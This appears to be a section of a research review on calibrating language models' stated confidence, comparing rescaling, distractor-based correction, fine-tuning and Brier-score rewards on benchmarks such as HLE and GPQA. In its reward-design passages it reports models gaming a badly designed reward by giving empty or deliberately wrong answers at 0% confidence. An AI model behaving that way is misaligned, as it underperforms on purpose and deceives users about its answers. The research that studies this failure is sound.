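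Kumaran's study included HLE and hard questions selected from SuperGPQA, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer and reasoning again and chose whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted whether a model would give or decline to give its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. This would explain why models state high confidence in wrong answers they are willing to give. Their choices were still somewhat informative about correctness, since models declined wrong answers more often than right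 ones in all 16 combinations, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

A simpler explanation for the difference in AUROC is that a model declines whenever its confidence falls below some level. Confidence would then predict its choices very well even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro with four models that answered without reasoning. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the models' choices, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether they were right (0.49).

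He also steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction specific to stated confidence, and the model declined to answer more often when steered towards low confidence. This shows that, on SimpleQA, stated confidence and the choice to answer share a cause inside that model. The HLE results are correlations, and a reasoning model's probability for its final answer is a poor measure of the evidence for that answer. On HLE, stated confidence could still be a poor estimate of correctness that the models also use to decide whether to answer.

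## Can training or prompting bring stated confidence into line with accuracy?

Training can bring a small model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on questions like those it trained on. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error usually remains large, and discrimination improves less than calibration. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, tested on trivia, general facts and mathematics, so it is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to GPQA or HLE.

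### Correcting the figure afterwards

The easiest method adjusts the model's stated confidence without changing the model. A researcher grades a few hundred answers, works out how often the model is right at each stated confidence, and corrects later figures to match. If answers at 95% are right half the time, each new "95%" becomes 50%. The researcher has to test the correction on different questions, because testing it on the same ones would make it look better than it is. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of rescaling as the standard treatment for token probabilities, where the correction is often a single temperature parameter.

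A correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can't improve discrimination. Gemma 4 31B, for example, stated a confidence of 100 almost every time, so nearly all its answers would get the same corrected figure.

The right correction also depends on the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seems to average about 97% confidence on HLE, where it gets 46% right. Suppose it also averages 97% on GPQA Diamond, where it gets 95% right. A correction fitted on Diamond would lower its confidence by 2 points, leaving it about 49 points overconfident on HLE. A correction fitted on HLE would leave it about 49 points underconfident on Diamond. On HLE alone, 500 marked questions would be enough to fit a simple correction, with 2,000 left to test it, and the calibration error would probably fall a lot.

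*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction that takes more computation. A second model reads the question and the first model's worked solution, then estimates the chance that the answer is right. Because it reads the solution, it can change which answers are ranked as more likely to be right. After training on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to mathematics problems, the second model raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.78 and cut ECE from 26 to 10 points on further problems. On five unfamiliar question sets, its AUROC was only 0.55 and its ECE was 33 points.

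### Asking for doubts, or for more reasoning

A prompt can ask the model to list its doubts before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues tried this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained only to give right answers. ECE fell from 37 to 34 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 46 to 39 on six other datasets. Accuracy dropped by about one point in both cases. The prompt change that cut o3's error on easy arithmetic had a larger effect, but that test included no expert questions.

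Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reliably improve its calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could tell how confident scientists were in 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists had labelled each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the models had to supply the label without seeing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label 41.7% of the time without reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a reasoning budget of up to 192 tokens, but fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens.

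The labels it chose also became too confident. On a numerical version of the scale, they averaged 6% above the scientists' labels without reasoning and 21% above them with 384 tokens of reasoning. The excess grew from 16% to 36% in a similar test on 1,053 substances and other exposures, which a cancer agency had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Accuracy on the climate statements recovered to 41.7% at the largest reasoning budget, and with 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than 5 points. The model also judged how confident scientists were in a statement, not how likely its own answer was to be right, as on HLE. On GPQA, Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning lowered ECE, though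 by only half as much as it raised accuracy.

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels from 48.7% to 89.3%. The panel prints each label right after its statement in a public report, so the model may simply have found them online.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

A model that knows little about a subject may accept whatever claim it reads. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The two claims can't both be true, so a total of 120% is too high.

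Their method has the model write rival answers and rate each one separately. If *p*₀ is its confidence in the original answer and *pᵢ* its confidence in rival *i*, the corrected figure is

*p*₀ / max(1, *p*₀ + Σᵢ *wᵢpᵢ*).

The weight *wᵢ* is small for a rival that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer, as judged by a separate language model. If two birth years each get 60% confidence, the corrected confidence is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. With three, it is 33%. The method then averages this figure with answer consistency, so if 40% of repeated attempts gave 1980, the final confidence in the two-year case would be 45%.

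Unlike rescaling, this correction can improve discrimination because it varies from question to question. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, total confidence over ten candidate answers tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong. Confidence was measured as the probability of "True", and so many answers had the maximum value that any threshold keeping a useful share of the right answers also kept about 24% of the wrong ones. The corrected values separated many of the answers tied at the maximum.

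Averaged over several models, the method's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.7 points lower than that of the best alternative on trivia and 9.2 points lower on SimpleQA's factual questions. With ten calls to the model, the method was better calibrated than answer consistency was with 100. BioASQ, the test set closest to expert science, has biomedical questions and isn't included in those averages.

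On GPQA, the other three options could serve as the alternative answers. HLE is harder because its entry check tended to select questions with wrong answers that models find convincing. The method lowers confidence only if the model finds an alternative plausible, so a model that is sure of one wrong answer and rejects all the others keeps its high confidence.

### Fine-tuning on confidence labels

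Fine-tuning trains a model on example replies that state the confidence it should have given. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B and preregistered his plan, including the result that would make him stop. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence used in the training example, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

Cacioli calls this label self-consistency, but unlike answer consistency, it depends on the reference answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent but gets a label of 5%.

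The plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left almost nothing but high labels. The model learned to state high confidence every time, and the experiment failed by its own rule:

| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers near maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
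| Planned training | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Training on all 2,000 questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |

The last row comes from an unplanned second attempt. Training on all the questions gave the model examples of low confidence, and discrimination improved sharply. When Cacioli shuffled the labels among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice with the format.

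After the second attempt, the model used only two confidence levels. Its answers at 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Overconfidence at the higher level and underconfidence at the lower one nearly cancelled out, so average confidence was almost equal to accuracy, but the ECE was still about 18 points. Rescaling the two levels to 77% and 22% would remove that error on these questions and leave AUROC at 0.774.

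Much of the improvement on trivia did not carry over to 498 MMLU questions, where AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on those questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprising gain that may come partly from a change in how the model formatted its replies. The result comes from one small model and one training run.

### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtract the answer's Brier score. With *y* for the usual reward and *p* for the stated confidence, the new reward is

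*R* = *y* − (*p* − *y*)².

Suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being right. The average of *y* is *q*, and the average Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), so the expected reward is

*q* − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating *p* = *q*, which makes the last term zero. Its average reward is then *q*², which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. Giving a worse answer for the sake of calibration would therefore lower the average reward.

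Without the first *y* in the reward, which rewards correct answers, the model would have a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score, and when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence. Its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty creates a similar incentive to answer wrongly. If the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, a model earns more reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained this way almost always gave an invalid answer, while one trained with the Brier score guessed sensibly and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse in this way, but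 it did slightly worse than the Brier version.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with key paragraphs missing:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
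| Same, with a second model judging answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

The ordinary reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA only by raising accuracy, and it left confidence useless for finding mistakes. Adding the Brier term improved both calibration and discrimination on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, showed the same pattern on the six other datasets. With the Brier term, its AUROC was 0.71 and its ECE was 17 points, compared with 0.62 and 29 points under the ordinary reward, and accuracy was the same.

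GPQA is one of the six other sets, so this is some of the most relevant evidence for expert science. But an average gain across the six sets doesn't establish a gain on GPQA. The average also covers trivia, short factual questions, common sense and two sets of mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues note that calibration varied considerably between sets. On the common-sense questions, for example, the ordinary reward produced good calibration by accident, because the model always stated 85% to 100% confidence and got about 90% right.

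The subject of the training questions matters too. Training with the Brier term on 15,000 mathematics problems instead gave an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 25 on five unfamiliar sets, again including GPQA, compared with 0.52 and 49 for the ordinary reward. One version that began with 500 worked examples of self-criticism was almost nine points less accurate on those sets than the ordinary reward. It often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt recovered most of the loss.

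Guo and colleagues used the same reward in a different notation, since 1 − (1 − *p*)² equals 2*p* − *p*². Their model's Brier score on factual questions fell from 0.504 to 0.166. If the model had always stated its final accuracy of 35.8% as its confidence, it would have scored 0.230. Its stated confidence therefore helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, though this may partly reflect differences in difficulty between question sets.

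### How a model's habits limit its training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model writes. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues argued that this limits training. They sampled replies to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, and fewer than 5% of each model's replies stated a confidence below 50%.

A model learns to state a sensible confidence more slowly if it rarely states it at the start. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 20% in the other. Stating 20% earns 0.56 more reward on average, but the study used eight attempts per question, so the chance that any of them states 20% is only about 8%. If π is the probability of stating 20%, the push towards that figure is proportional to π(1 − π), which makes it about 25 times weaker here than if the model stated the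 two figures equally often.

During training with the Brier term, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few values. Reusing the same values slows learning but doesn't prevent it, since AUROC on the final mathematics tests was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence label halfway between the share of attempts that were right and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30% of the attempts were right, a right attempt is labeled 65% and a wrong one 15%. The labels still average 30%, but they also train the model to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones.

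The training set then includes the same number of examples for each confidence label, from low to high. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones. This addresses the problem Cacioli tried to avoid by leaving out questions with wrong answers.

The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of the training, and eight unfamiliar sets:

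| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 34.4 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 46.9 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 14.2 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 25.5 |
| Brier-term reward only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 14.5 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 31.2 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 67.2% | 0.86 | 8.6 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 18.2 |

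On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE, but the model became less confident overall and worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes. Adding reinforcement learning made up for this loss in discrimination, and the combination did better than reinforcement learning alone on every measure. CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination when combined with four other reward methods.

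Wang and colleagues also combined the training with repeated attempts. They took the most common answer and used the average confidence stated with it, rather than the consistency of the answers, as the measure of confidence. With this method, adding CalibSFT to the Brier-term reward cut ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on mathematics and from 30.5 to 18.2 on the unfamiliar sets. Compared with asking once, repeating the question slightly raised accuracy and AUROC but did not clearly improve calibration.

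The researchers looked for a confidence threshold that would reliably keep errors below 20% of accepted answers. On the unfamiliar sets, no threshold achieved this after training with the reward alone. When CalibSFT came before the reward training, the model could answer 20% of the questions within that limit, compared with about 55% if its confidence had perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

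### What remains on hard, unfamiliar questions

The 16 sets include neither GPQA nor HLE. The nearest match to HLE in difficulty is three sets of factual questions on which the model got less than a quarter right:

| Question set | Accuracy after both stages | ECE, reward only | ECE, CalibSFT then reward | AUROC, reward only | AUROC, CalibSFT then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQOpen | 23.8% | 52 | 31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
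| PopQA | 21.2% | 48 | 32 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| WebQuestions | 24.6% | 56 | 36 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Here CalibSFT lowered ECE by 16 to 22 points but barely changed discrimination, so nearly all of the improvement came from lower average confidence. The model was still heavily overconfident. Its Brier score on NQOpen was 0.264, while stating 23.8% confidence for every answer would have given 0.181. These questions are factual, and a model's confidence might track its accuracy better or worse on quantum mechanics problems.

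Training on expert science questions might work better than training on mathematics and hoping the improvement transfers, but few such questions are available. Wang and colleagues used about 37,000 mathematics questions, while GPQA has 448 questions and HLE has 2,500. A developer that trained on either benchmark could not then use the same questions to test whether its model's calibration had improved.
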